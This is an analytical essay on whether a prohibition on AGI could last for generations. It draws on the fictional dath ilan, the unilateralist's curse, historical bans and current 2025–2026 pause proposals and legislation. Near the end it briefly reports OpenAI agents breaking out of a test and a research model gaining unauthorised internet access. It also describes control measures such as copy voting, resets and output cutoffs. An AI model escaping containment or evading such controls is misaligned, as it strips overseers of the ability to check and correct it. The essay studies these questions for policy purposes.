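Dath ilan's markets give a 97 percent chance that the frozen dead will return. For that to be right, the total risk before then must be about 3 percent. If the wait is 200 years, the average yearly risk can be no more than about one in 6,600.

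Nobody could confirm a figure like that from experience. As a rule of thumb, n years without a failure rule out only yearly risks above about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. The United States has apparently kept Nixon's promise on germ weapons for 57 years, but that record is still compatible with a yearly risk of 5 percent. The Keepers would need about 20,000 years without a failure to confirm a risk as low as one in 6,600.

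Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply the same arithmetic to the risk that technology destroys civilization. A society that stops all technological development keeps whatever yearly risk it has already reached, so catastrophe eventually becomes certain. In their example, if the world were set back to 1924 again and again, one of the past century's nuclear standoffs would presumably end in war. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is usually above zero and may be high.

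This is a good argument against freezing all technology, but a weaker one against banning AGI alone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result assumes that all technologies speed up or slow down together, and they accept that delaying a particularly dangerous one may reduce the risk. They also consider dangers that come from running an experiment, which a society can avoid by never running it. AGI seems to pose that kind of danger.

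Yearly risks might fall as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they spend more on safety. A growing society could therefore afford better enforcement of its ban every decade. But the same growth would also make AGI easier to build, and a permanent ban would require enforcement to outpace that forever.

### Better judgement and more people who need it

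Good judgement makes each person less likely to break the ban by mistake, but the ban has to survive the mistakes of everyone who could break it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies groups of well-meaning people who can each take some step alone but disagree about whether it would do good. The most optimistic member ends up deciding for everyone. This is the unilateralist's curse, and honest errors are enough to cause it, even without selfishness or bias.

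In their model, each of N people estimates the value of the step with some random error. Suppose the step is harmful, and let p be the chance that any one person mistakes it for a good idea. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If the harm is as large as one standard deviation of the errors in people's estimates of it, each person has about a 16 percent chance of going ahead. The chance that at least one person does is about 50 percent in a group of four and 97 percent in a group of 20.

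The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat was one such well-meaning person. In 1939 he realized that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he came to believe that Germany was likely to build a bomb, and he confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. His restraint lasted only until circumstances changed, as they will many times over several generations.

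Dath ilan's schools would make such errors smaller. If they halved the typical error, it would take about 30 people to reach a 50 percent chance that somebody goes ahead, and if they cut it to a quarter of its original size, it would take about 22,000.

However, a cleverer population has many more people who could build an AGI. Suppose, for illustration, that building one requires an IQ of 160, and that IQs vary as much in dath ilan as on Earth. Earth would have about 260,000 such people. Dath ilan has about an eighth of Earth's population but an average IQ of 143, so it would have about 130 million. Even if their errors were a quarter of the usual size, some 4,000 of them would wrongly conclude that building AGI was a good idea. Errors would have to shrink to about a sixth of the usual size before it became unlikely that even one of them would make this mistake. Even that assumes errors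 follow a bell curve, and real populations usually contain more extreme opinions than a bell curve predicts.

Someone with mistaken beliefs about AGI research still needs computers and colleagues to do it. Restrictions on chips help by reducing the number of people who can attempt it, whatever they believe. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that as powerful AI spreads to more groups, more of them can do their own advanced research, and a coordinated pause becomes harder.

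Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways to counter the unilateralist's curse. People can share their evidence, though when the evidence is dangerous, sharing it may be what they are trying to avoid. They can also require a higher estimated benefit before acting alone. In one version of the model, the threshold is 0.54 standard deviations when two people could act, and 1 when four could. Or they can follow the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought" and leave the decision to a vote, a law or a chosen person, even if they privately disagree.

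Some readers doubt that the unilateralist's curse is bad. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act without society's consent, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks and whistleblowers have often done good. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War even though most colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't. But a misaligned AGI, unlike the mistakes of earlier mavericks, might do damage the world couldn't recover from.

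*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* discusses a more promising reply, that people can learn from what others have declined to do. A dath ilani who thinks of AGI, and notices that nobody in a world of brilliant people has ever mentioned it, has good reason to suspect that wiser people decided against it. This reasoning restrains only people who trust those who made the decision.

### Whether a ban needs a world without rivals

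Two rival states might agree to stop even if neither is unusually wise. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models a choice between racing and caution, with a 15 percent chance that superintelligence leads to catastrophe. If both states consider catastrophe worse than defeat and are nearly level in the race, each does best by pausing.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calculates how confident of victory a country would have to be before it broke an agreement. Suppose that keeping the agreement is worth 1 unit, winning a race is worth 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe is worth nothing. If a race has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, a country that would otherwise win with probability p gains by cheating only if

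0.9 × 1.5 × p > 1,

which means that p must be above 74 percent. Few governments could be that sure.

These models explain how a halt could start, but it would last for generations only if every government kept reaching the same conclusion. If two states each have an independent 1 percent chance of leaving the agreement in any year, it has a 13 percent chance of lasting a century. With five such states, the chance is 0.7 percent. A single world government with the same 1 percent annual chance of abandoning the halt would have a 37 percent chance of maintaining it for a century.

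The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar problem. Only one of its 191 members, North Korea, has announced its withdrawal in 56 years, which is an excellent rate per member. But if one departure were enough to end the world, the treaty would have failed in 2003.

### How long states and their bans last

A world government would also have to survive. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) applied medical researchers' methods for studying death rates to premodern states, and found that the risk of a state's ending rose steeply for about its first two centuries and then leveled off. Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) reports that the sample covered 324 states over four thousand years, up to 1800. A constant yearly risk of 0.5 percent would produce the same 200-year average. At that rate, a state would have a 61 percent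 chance of lasting a century and less than a 1 percent chance of lasting a thousand years.

*The vulnerability of aging states* notes that some states persist for millennia because the risk of ending stops rising with age. The figures also depend on what counts as an ending. According to CSER, the Cambridge center for research on existential risk that helped compile the data, a strict definition counts a state as ended once it has lost its independence for more than 25 years. A ban could also last longer or shorter than its state, since a successor could take it over or a healthy state could repeal it.

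A world government might last longer than these states did, because no outside power could conquer it. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) lists foreign intervention among the main reasons that past governments fell, along with coups, new technologies that favored new values, and the deaths of leaders. It cites a claim that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but it also cites an analysis by Sandberg finding that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Dath ilan would still face all of these dangers except foreign intervention.

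Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns (1603–1867) is the nearest historical test of a ban under a unified government with few foreign contacts. *Giving Up the Gun*, a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English, argued that the Japanese gave up firearms for more than 200 years after 1637. Kirkus Reviews called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock".

Japanese historians reject this account. *Giving Up the Gun* (Enomoto 2018), an article that borrows Perrin's title, sets out their evidence. Villagers in the main parts of the Kumamoto domain owned 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In 1687, villagers in the Matsumoto domain owned more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors had only 200. The earlier decree that supposedly disarmed the peasants had mostly targeted the wearing of swords, which marked a man as a warrior. Farmers needed guns to shoot boar and deer.

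The Japanese did limit shooting at each other. Villages registered their guns with the domain and decided who could be trusted with one. The central government threatened to wipe out any village that used weapons in a dispute over land or water. When peasants rose against their lords, they fired guns only as signals, and the lords generally did not fire on them. Enomoto describes this as an informal agreement, which lords kept partly because they would lose their legitimacy if they broke it.

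Perrin may have been partly right about technology. The historian Alexander Astroth, quoted in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (lupusyonderboy, 2021), argues that the shoguns deliberately ended the manufacture and improvement of guns. "Ended" is too strong, because gunsmiths continued to make some guns under license. Others think peace mattered more, since nobody needed better weapons. Either way, Japanese guns improved very little in two centuries, although an estimated 150,000 to 200,000 remained in circulation.

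Japan's rulers kept guns from improving for a long time without being unusually wise. They had no serious foreign enemy, and they could punish anyone at home. When an American fleet arrived in 1853, the government began to rearm. This suggests that a lack of rivals and the power to enforce restrictions can keep a technology from improving for that long, even under rulers with ordinary judgement. But a ban on AGI might fail because of a single illicit project, whereas the shoguns could tolerate thousands of illicit guns.

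A ban like dath ilan's needs good judgement, because somebody has to recognize a danger that has never occurred and later officials have to remember why it matters. But good judgement seems to help more with starting such a ban than with keeping it going.

### Dath ilan's safeguards

Dath ilan relies on a combination of safeguards. Each deals with a real danger, and each creates another.

A single world government prevents an arms race, and it means no foreign fleet can arrive to pressure dath ilan, as one did in Japan in 1853. But one coup, one corrupt faction or one bad reform could end the ban everywhere. Dath ilan guards against tyranny with a yearly festival at which citizens rehearse overthrowing the government, according to LessWrong's page on dath ilan. A real uprising, however, could give control of the secret project to people who had never heard of AGI or its dangers.

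**Deference to the Keepers** is a direct remedy for the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would lift the curse if everybody followed it. The Keepers are a much better choice, but if they make a mistake, everyone who defers to them makes it too. Compliance also has to be almost total, because even if 99.9 percent of 130 million people obey, 130,000 don't.

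Deference may also weaken over time. The first Representatives knew the highest Keeper and could judge her character. Their successors have to trust an order whose greatest successes are secret, so they cannot easily tell whether it is still as good as it once was.

By trading in markets, the Keepers can warn against a policy without explaining why. This prevents some disasters, but it makes the markets less useful. A price normally combines what many traders know, but if most traders don't know about AGI and the Keepers have enough money to outbid them, the price reflects only the Keepers' opinion. An unexplained bid is also a clue, because anyone who sees the Keepers oppose more teaching of computer science may wonder what is wrong with computers. Markets also cannot reward traders for correctly predicting human extinction.

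A commenter in *how would you build dath ilan on earth* doubts that such markets could constrain a government, arguing that economics is "downstream of power" and that powerful people would manipulate the markets or shut them down. The commenter also doubts that a whole population would stay well educated in economics. Dath ilan avoids the problem because its rulers want honest markets, so the setting again assumes the conclusion.

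**Surveillance** limits the harm that people who reject the Keepers' advice can do. It is the only safeguard here that would stop a determined dissenter, so it is probably the one the ban needs most. Its weakness is that it needs inspectors, who may miss forbidden work unless they know what to look for, which means knowing the secret. The same equipment would help any faction that wanted to seize power, and would make the yearly rehearsal for overthrowing the government much less useful.

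Hiding history keeps people from working out how quickly computers can improve, but it also deprives them of the best evidence that the ban is wise. Officials a century from now will have to decide whether to renew the ban, and most of them will be unable to read about earlier technologies that went wrong or governments that abused emergency powers. If they cannot check the reasons for the ban, they may keep it after it has stopped making sense or drop it just before they need it.

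The secret project supervises many of the people best able to build AGI and gives them a way to make the ban unnecessary. It also puts them in one place with the best computers and everything known about the problem. The project might need only months to build an AGI, while outsiders might need decades. If it employs 200,000 people, and each has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of deliberately starting a dangerous system, the yearly risk is about 2 percent. Requiring several people to approve each experiment would greatly reduce this risk. It would not help if most of the staff wrongly came to believe that they had solved alignment, which people who have worked on the problem all their lives may be eager to believe.

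### Secrets that persistent people can guess

Brennan, who belongs to the community that enjoys these stories, makes fun of the secrecy in *dark ilan*. Its hero, Vellam, is a cheese inspector of average intelligence for dath ilan. He works out the truth about AGI and keeps it to himself for two years. He reports it only because he would rather be shut away in the secret laboratory than inspect any more cheese.

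In the laboratory he learns that one in ten people there guessed the secret on their own. At that rate, 20,000 people in a project of 200,000 would have guessed it. If each had a one in a thousand chance of telling the public before reporting to a Keeper, about 20 would have told. Keeping the secret depends on the most stubborn and least cooperative people who discover it, and a high average level of good sense does little to control them.

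Vellam then finds more gaps. No shipping route crosses a certain triangle of the Pacific, and nobody publishes the data that would show this, so he assembles it himself. Civilization spends heavily on rehearsing for an alien invasion that has never happened. When he takes his suspicions to a Keeper, he notices that she never tells him he is wrong. Keepers swear not to lie, so this suggests he is onto something.

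She eventually admits that the universe is full of misaligned superintelligences, and that the Keepers hid history because it records people's dealings with them. The Keepers use the lesser secret of AGI to test who can be trusted with this larger one. The story is a comedy, but it makes the serious criticism that once citizens have agreed not to ask about one subject, they can't tell what else their rulers are using that agreement to hide.

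A LessWrong commenter made the simpler objection that if the people of dath ilan coordinate so well, their leaders could tell them that AGI is possible and dangerous, and they could agree not to build it. The commenter thought dath ilan's special abilities would help much more with open restraint than with hiding the idea of powerful AI from a billion clever people.

If restraint were open, people could check the reasoning, report suspicious projects and teach their children why the ban exists. But far more people would also know what to attempt, and among so many, a few would try. Secrecy might therefore work better for the first few years, while there are no controls on hardware, and openness for the generations after that.

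### How rare a dath ilan would be

In another LessWrong exchange, a participant proposed a thought experiment in which human history runs many times from the invention of fire, stopping each time just before people can build superintelligence. The experiment compares the number of worlds that resemble Earth with the number that resemble dath ilan. The participant suggested possible ratios from one to one up to a million to one.

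Another participant guessed that worlds like dath ilan would probably be the much rarer kind, and put the overall chance at around 10 percent, with enormous uncertainty. People don't seem naturally suited to coordination on that scale, and nothing in Earth's history comes close. Most of the 10 percent came from the possibility that some early accident had made our history unusual, which nobody can rule out with only one history to look at.

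The same participant noted that a ban would require a society to become good at coordinating before it could build AGI, and that the time between the two could be quite short. Dath ilan's kind of coordination seems to require widespread mathematical skill, which may not appear long before AI does. Even in the fiction, dath ilan rebuilt itself around the ban only after recognizing the danger, so it must already have been very different from Earth.

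### Using AGI to keep a ban on AGI

*AGI and Lock-in* makes the most detailed argument that an institution could last almost forever. Lock-in means that an institution or a set of values is protected from change for a very long time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve an institution for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. One of their examples is an institution that enforces a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction.

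The argument begins with how an institution could preserve the purpose of its laws. A written law cannot anticipate every question, and later readers cannot ask the people who wrote it what they meant. An institution with AGI could store a digital mind that understood the law's purpose and restart it from the original copy whenever a hard case came up. Officials enforcing a ban on dangerous computers could ask it about machines that nobody had imagined when the ban began. Copies in many places would protect it from local disasters, and standard error correction would keep the data intact.

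The institution would also need loyal staff. AGI workers would not age or need successors. The institution could often reset them to a state it had already tested, have less experienced copies supervise them, and let several copies vote on each decision. If each copy independently had a 1 percent chance of making a given dangerous error, the chance of a majority making it would be about 0.03 percent with three copies and about 0.001 percent with five.

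Finally, the institution would have to defend itself. If most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it control, it could produce loyal AGIs that far outnumbered people, and could watch everyone closely enough to stop any rival. In 2022, processors with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, and the price has historically fallen quickly. Dath ilan would have no AGIs, so it would have to recruit its watchers from the population they were watching.

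The institution could meet the condition for permanence without being perfect at the start. It could make itself safe for a few decades, use that time to make itself safe for a few centuries, and keep adding copies and checks so that the yearly risk fell fast enough for the total risk over all years to stay finite.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are less confident about keeping AGIs loyal than about storing information or defending the institution, since extra copies protect against independent errors but not against a flaw that all the copies share. They are most confident about an institution that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could stop all progress and so never face a new situation. That would mean the stagnation that opponents of a ban fear. They claim only that such institutions would be feasible, not that anyone is likely to build one.

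All of this assumes that people have already built AGI and learned to align it. The alignment might be fairly easy, since the AGIs would not have to be smarter than humans or compete with less careful designs. Without AGIs it could trust, a society would have to rely on human officials, whose successors might change their minds, so the surest way to suppress AGI indefinitely may require building it first. But a society that could trust AGIs to enforce its ban would have lost its main reason for banning all AGI, and would only need to stop people from building misaligned ones.

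Dath ilan's ban needs to last only until its secret project succeeds, when it intends to stop relying on human officials. People who never want anyone to build AGI have no such end point, and the yearly risk of their ban failing would have to keep falling without help from such a project.

The government might get some help from weaker systems. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that AI well below human level in some areas, or other technologies altogether, might be enough for extreme stability. A program that looks for unusual electricity use, for example, would be safe. But hidden researchers would learn to disguise their work, and a system that could recognize disguised AGI research would have to understand a good deal of it. Each improvement to the monitoring system would therefore bring the government closer to breaking its own ban, even as it made outsiders less likely to do so.

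## What real proposals to pause or halt AI would do

A halt on Earth would have to begin with human officials. The most detailed plan for one, a fifteen-article draft agreement that MIRI's technical governance team published in November 2025, divides the work between two rival governments. Scher and colleagues, who wrote it, did not expect anyone to sign it soon, but they wanted a text ready in case a crisis or near miss changed leaders' minds.

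### A coalition of two rivals

The United States and China would found the coalition, because most of the leading developers are there. Scher and colleagues think that if only those two stopped, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Members would therefore keep AI chips from outsiders and press them to join. The two founders would sit on an Executive Council that acts by unanimous consent and can admit other states. A technical body under the council, much like the IAEA, would track chips, supervise training runs and maintain the list of restricted research.

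Anyone could train a model with up to 10^22 FLOP without permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to report its code, its data and the compute it expected to use, and could start only after both American and Chinese inspectors had approved. Larger training runs would be illegal. Post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable product, would have a cap of 10^23 FLOP.

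These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek's R1 model took about four times as much compute as the ceiling allows. According to MIRI, about 30 models had taken more than ten times the ceiling by 2025, beginning with GPT-4. People could keep using such models, but nobody could train a new one with that much compute.

Better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, so the draft also restricts research on more efficient chips, ways to split a training run among distant sites, and methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Members would prohibit some of this work and supervise the rest. Narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars would still be allowed.

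Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted research, so governments could keep track of them through interviews and informants. Inspectors would also check medium-sized training runs, which could use only approved methods. An unfamiliar algorithm in one of these runs would probably mean that somebody had been doing forbidden research.

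A member under suspicion would have five days to answer an inquiry, and others could demand an inspection at short notice. Penalties would start with extra monitoring, the surrender of chips, sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members could launch a cyber or military attack on a facility developing superintelligence. The attackers would have to explain themselves in public, limit the harm to others and stop once the project stopped.

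Because the council acts unanimously, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself, as the Soviet Union could under the Biological Weapons Convention. The draft partly offsets this by having both countries run their own intelligence checks and letting members act on credible evidence. But few governments would bomb a data center in a country with a large nuclear arsenal. The threat of attack is most believable against states that neither the United States nor China would protect.

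A member could leave on 12 months' notice, compared with three under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The others could use that time to make sure the departing member did not keep the means to build superintelligence. A year is also how long the follower in Gan's model needs to catch up with a leader that has halted. However, a government that meant to race might not wait out the notice or cooperate during it. The agreement has no end date. Members would review it every three years and could lift the restrictions once they met conditions such as a long record of success in alignment research.

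MIRI sketches a gradual path to binding limits. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and would start tracking chips at home. Later they would open secure channels between officials, warn each other of major training runs and test inspection methods together. The White House has taken steps toward one small part of this, a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive.

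### What could defeat the draft agreement

Scher and colleagues name countries that stay outside the agreement and members that run secret projects as particular threats. They also worry about sudden discoveries. By one estimate, the Transformer cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold, as much as two years of ordinary progress. Another such discovery could undermine the limits with little warning, and a different approach to AI might hardly need large computers.

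The agreement would also leave most AI chips running under supervision, so a country that openly broke it could start training at once. If members instead destroyed the chips and closed the factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give the others ample time to intervene. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter warning so that people can keep using the AI they already have. Otherwise, they would be asking governments to scrap an industry as well as stop its growth.

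In November 2025 they judged that the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that it might not remain so. If somebody trained a system able to do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control how people ran existing models as well as how they trained new ones, which would require more invasive inspections.

That may already have happened. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) cites a November 2026 estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Adopting the draft now would probably mean restricting what today's best models may work on. It is easier for inspectors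 to tell whether a data center is training a model than whether a running model is inventing a better algorithm or fixing an ordinary program.

Under the draft, the United States would also lose its lead in AI, inspectors would learn some secrets, and governments would gain powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues answer the last point by replying that without the draft's restrictions, a company could build a superintelligence it controls, and between one and ten people might then hold more power than anyone in history. This is a good reply to people who expect alignment to succeed, but it is less relevant to those who share MIRI's pessimism, because nobody would control a misaligned superintelligence.

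### Plan A and its eleven years

*AI 2040: Plan A* is a recommendation from the AI Futures Project, which thinks the plan is plausible enough to aim for. In its scenario, AI becomes the main issue in the 2028 American election, and the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029. They share data about their research so that each can check the other's safeguards. Between 2030 and 2035 they let AI improve until it matches the best human experts. They then pause for five years to work on alignment, before resuming in 2040 and continuing to superintelligence.

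Plan A permits systems that match the best experts, which count as AGI, and holds back only more capable ones. The world it describes still changes enormously in the meantime, with only 8 percent of Americans doing paid work by the mid-2030s. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the project, told Semafor.

The schedule makes Plan A much easier to sustain than a permanent ban. If two countries each had a 1 percent chance of leaving in any year, the agreement would have an 80 percent chance of lasting the 11 years from 2029 to 2040, compared with a 13 percent chance of lasting a century. Both countries would also get most of the benefits of AI during those 11 years, so they would have less reason to leave.

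However, Plan A lets the world's stock of chips grow, which is why Davidson fears an extremely fast race if the deal collapses. Some readers also object that the plan largely discounts the chance that a small laboratory will build superintelligence without much compute. In the scenario, the two governments sign in 2029, one year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive. If negotiations ran late or AI improved a little faster than the project expects, they would sign too late.

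### Gates, and a bill in Congress

*Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre's 2025 essay proposing limits on computation, calls AGI and superintelligence "gates" that people should keep closed. Aguirre argues that the danger comes from systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. Developers could still build tools with one or two of these properties, such as a highly capable program that only predicts the shapes of proteins. Anyone who combined all three would face strict liability, so victims could claim damages without proving negligence.

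Two caps on computing power would block the development of AGI until countries agreed to raise them. Nobody could use more than 10^27 FLOP to train a system, or run one at more than 10^20 FLOP per second. The second cap, roughly the output of 100,000 H100 chips, would limit how many copies of a model could work together and how fast they could think. The MIRI draft has no equivalent of this second cap.

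Aguirre's training cap is a thousand times higher than MIRI's. If training methods become three times as efficient every year, developers working under MIRI's cap would need a little over six years to achieve what Aguirre's would allow immediately. Training compute has grown so fast that a limit that looked high in early 2025 may already be below the amount used to train the largest models.

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it later that month. In the announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, they point out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to stop if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards. They also cite OpenAI agents that broke out of a test in July, and OpenAI's delay of nearly two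 weeks in discovering the breakout.

Sanders and Casar's bill combines a pause with indefinite suppression. Development of advanced AI would stop until a new federal department had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. The ban on superintelligence would be permanent, and the department would supervise the destruction of any that is built. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, so the ban covers AGI too. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

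The bill's full text goes further than its summary. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reports that the bill prohibits anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "precursor" traits. These include the ability to automate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. The sponsors said in their press release that current models could do both. Taken literally, the bill would make it a crime to possess models that companies already run, whereas even the MIRI draft would let people keep using them. Reason also objects that people could be convicted for recklessness, without having meant to break the law.

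Congress could fix these problems by narrowing the definitions, but an American law cannot close a laboratory in another country. Abroad, the bill would only commit the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls.

### Slowing down without stopping

Many people inside AI companies want something milder. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that would let the world "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A government could do this without slowing AI development. The tools would still be useful, because Baker and colleagues found that much of the equipment for checking compliance with an agreement has yet to be built or tested.

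Amodei followed in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing so quickly since the summer that developers had to slow down and let their work on risks catch up. He called for outside evaluators inside the companies, a pace set jointly by industry and democratic governments, and talks with China alongside continued export controls. In his November essay, he rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first and the world would lose great benefits. He also believes AI can be built safely.

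The November essay proposes a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, sets out its provisions. Companies would assess a frontier model's risks whenever they began to train it or use it internally. The government or licensed testers could block a model's training as well as its release. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors do. Developers could not train or deploy models beyond certain levels of ability unless safety and security had improved to match.

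The remaining part is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve the next one. The essay suggests a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this wait for itself, which could get longer (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026). The company may still use the new model for safety and security work during the wait. It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei considers the delay substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026).

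The effect of such a wait depends on how quickly each generation of models follows the last. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, optimistically assumes six more generations after self-improvement takes off. If the first took six months to build and each later one took half as long as the one before, all six would take just under a year. Waiting 14 days after each would add 84 days, while waiting 75 days after each would add nearly 15 months.

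The legal wait would matter most at the end of this example, when the sixth generation takes less than a week to build and a 75-day wait would largely set the pace. These figures are upper limits because a company could continue research with its older models while it waited. The wait also ends whether or not anyone has learned to control the new model. Only the testers' power to block a model, and the rule that safety must keep up with ability, could turn the law into an actual halt.

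Britain's proposal is the least restrictive. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office wrote in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. None of these would stop anyone from building AGI. But governments that had agreed to disclose incidents and accept independent checks would have less to negotiate if they later wanted a halt.

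### OpenAI's eleven days

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models on 20 September 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and resumed on 1 October. It had announced a two-week pause of some training in August. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

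OpenAI's eleven-day pause is useful evidence that a company can stop its most valuable work at short notice without a law or an agreement with its competitors. Like the American pause on gain-of-function research, it followed accidents and ended when the people in charge adopted new procedures. OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to continue. The pause was also too short to weaken its competitive position much. A pause long enough to solve alignment would give competitors time to overtake the company, which would then face much more pressure to resume early.

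### The proposals beside dath ilan

| Plan | Who must agree | What it stops | How anyone checks | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dath ilan | One world government, on the advice of the Keepers | Open AGI research and faster chips | Mass surveillance | A solution to alignment |
| Draft agreement | The United States and China, then nearly everyone | Training above 10^24 FLOP and research toward superintelligence | Chip tracking, inspectors, interviews and spies | Strong evidence that superintelligence would be safe |
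| Plan A | The United States and China, by 2029 | Anything beyond the best human experts, then all advances from 2035 | Declared data centers and shared research data | A planned restart in 2040 |
| Aguirre's gates | National governments, then an international body of states | Training above 10^27 FLOP and running above 10^20 FLOP a second | Records of chips and computation | An international agreement to raise the caps |
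| Sanders–Casar bill | Congress and the president | Advanced development for a time, superintelligence for good | A new federal department | Safety rules end the pause; only repeal ends the ban |
| Employees' letter | The American government, then others | Nothing yet | Tools that somebody still has to develop | Nothing to end |
| Speed-limit law | Congress and the president | The use of each new frontier model to improve the next | Embedded evaluators and outside testers | 60 to 90 days for each model |
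| Manchester Compact | The G20 governments | Nothing directly | Disclosure and independent checks | No planned end |
| OpenAI's pause | One company | Training and testing of its strongest models | The company itself | New safeguards, after 11 days |

The draft agreement would suffer most from the lack of a world government like dath ilan's, because its two leading members would have to police each other. Plan A has the same problem for a shorter time. The U.S. government could enforce the Sanders–Casar bill and the speed-limit law with its courts and police, but only inside the United States. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A domestic speed limit could use up part of that lead, and a domestic ban of any length would use up all of it.

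None of the plans has dath ilan's early start, so inspectors would have to find millions of chips and supervise models that already exist. The plans also lack a project on the scale of dath ilan's to use the time. The MIRI draft mentions a globally monitored project as a possible condition for lifting the limits, and Plan A sets aside five years for alignment, but the Manchester Compact and the employees' letter are about control rather than finding a way to finish.

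The real plans don't require much of what makes dath ilan strange. Their reasons are public, so nobody has to hide history or discourage the teaching of computer science. Inspectors from rival countries could check one another's work, and governments would not have to defer to an order of Keepers. As long as dangerous systems need large computers, ordinary citizens don't have to be unusually wise or obedient, because most of them could not build such a system. Plan A does not need an institution that outlives its founders, though the draft agreement might if alignment took decades.

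### Too weak, or too convenient

People who want a halt consider Amodei's plan far too weak. After the September essay, Häggström compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said that Amodei proposed slowing to 50 when he needed to stop the car. After reading about the 14 days, Häggström thought 85 would have been more accurate. The comparison is fair to Anthropic's own wait, but less fair to the proposed law, which would let outside testers force a stop.

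The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the strategy behind the plan. Anthropic tries to lead the field so that other companies will copy its safety practices, a strategy Amodei calls a "race to the top". Mowshowitz considers those practices woefully inadequate and thinks Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence pushes its competitors to pursue it too. But he agrees with Amodei that federal law should set a minimum that states are free to exceed, and that companies should remain liable for the harm they cause.

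Other critics suspect that the plan serves Anthropic's interests. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent regulation to its own advantage, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Amodei acknowledged in September that Anthropic's support for regulation had drawn this accusation before. From the opposite political direction, Karpf asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow.

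The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Tighter export controls would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and a large company can afford auditors more easily than a small one just reaching the frontier. But the speed limit would first restrict whichever company had the strongest new model, and companies far behind the frontier would be exempt. Investors did not seem to expect the plan to cost Anthropic much. Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day the essay appeared, although they had been volatile since the company went public less than two weeks earlier.

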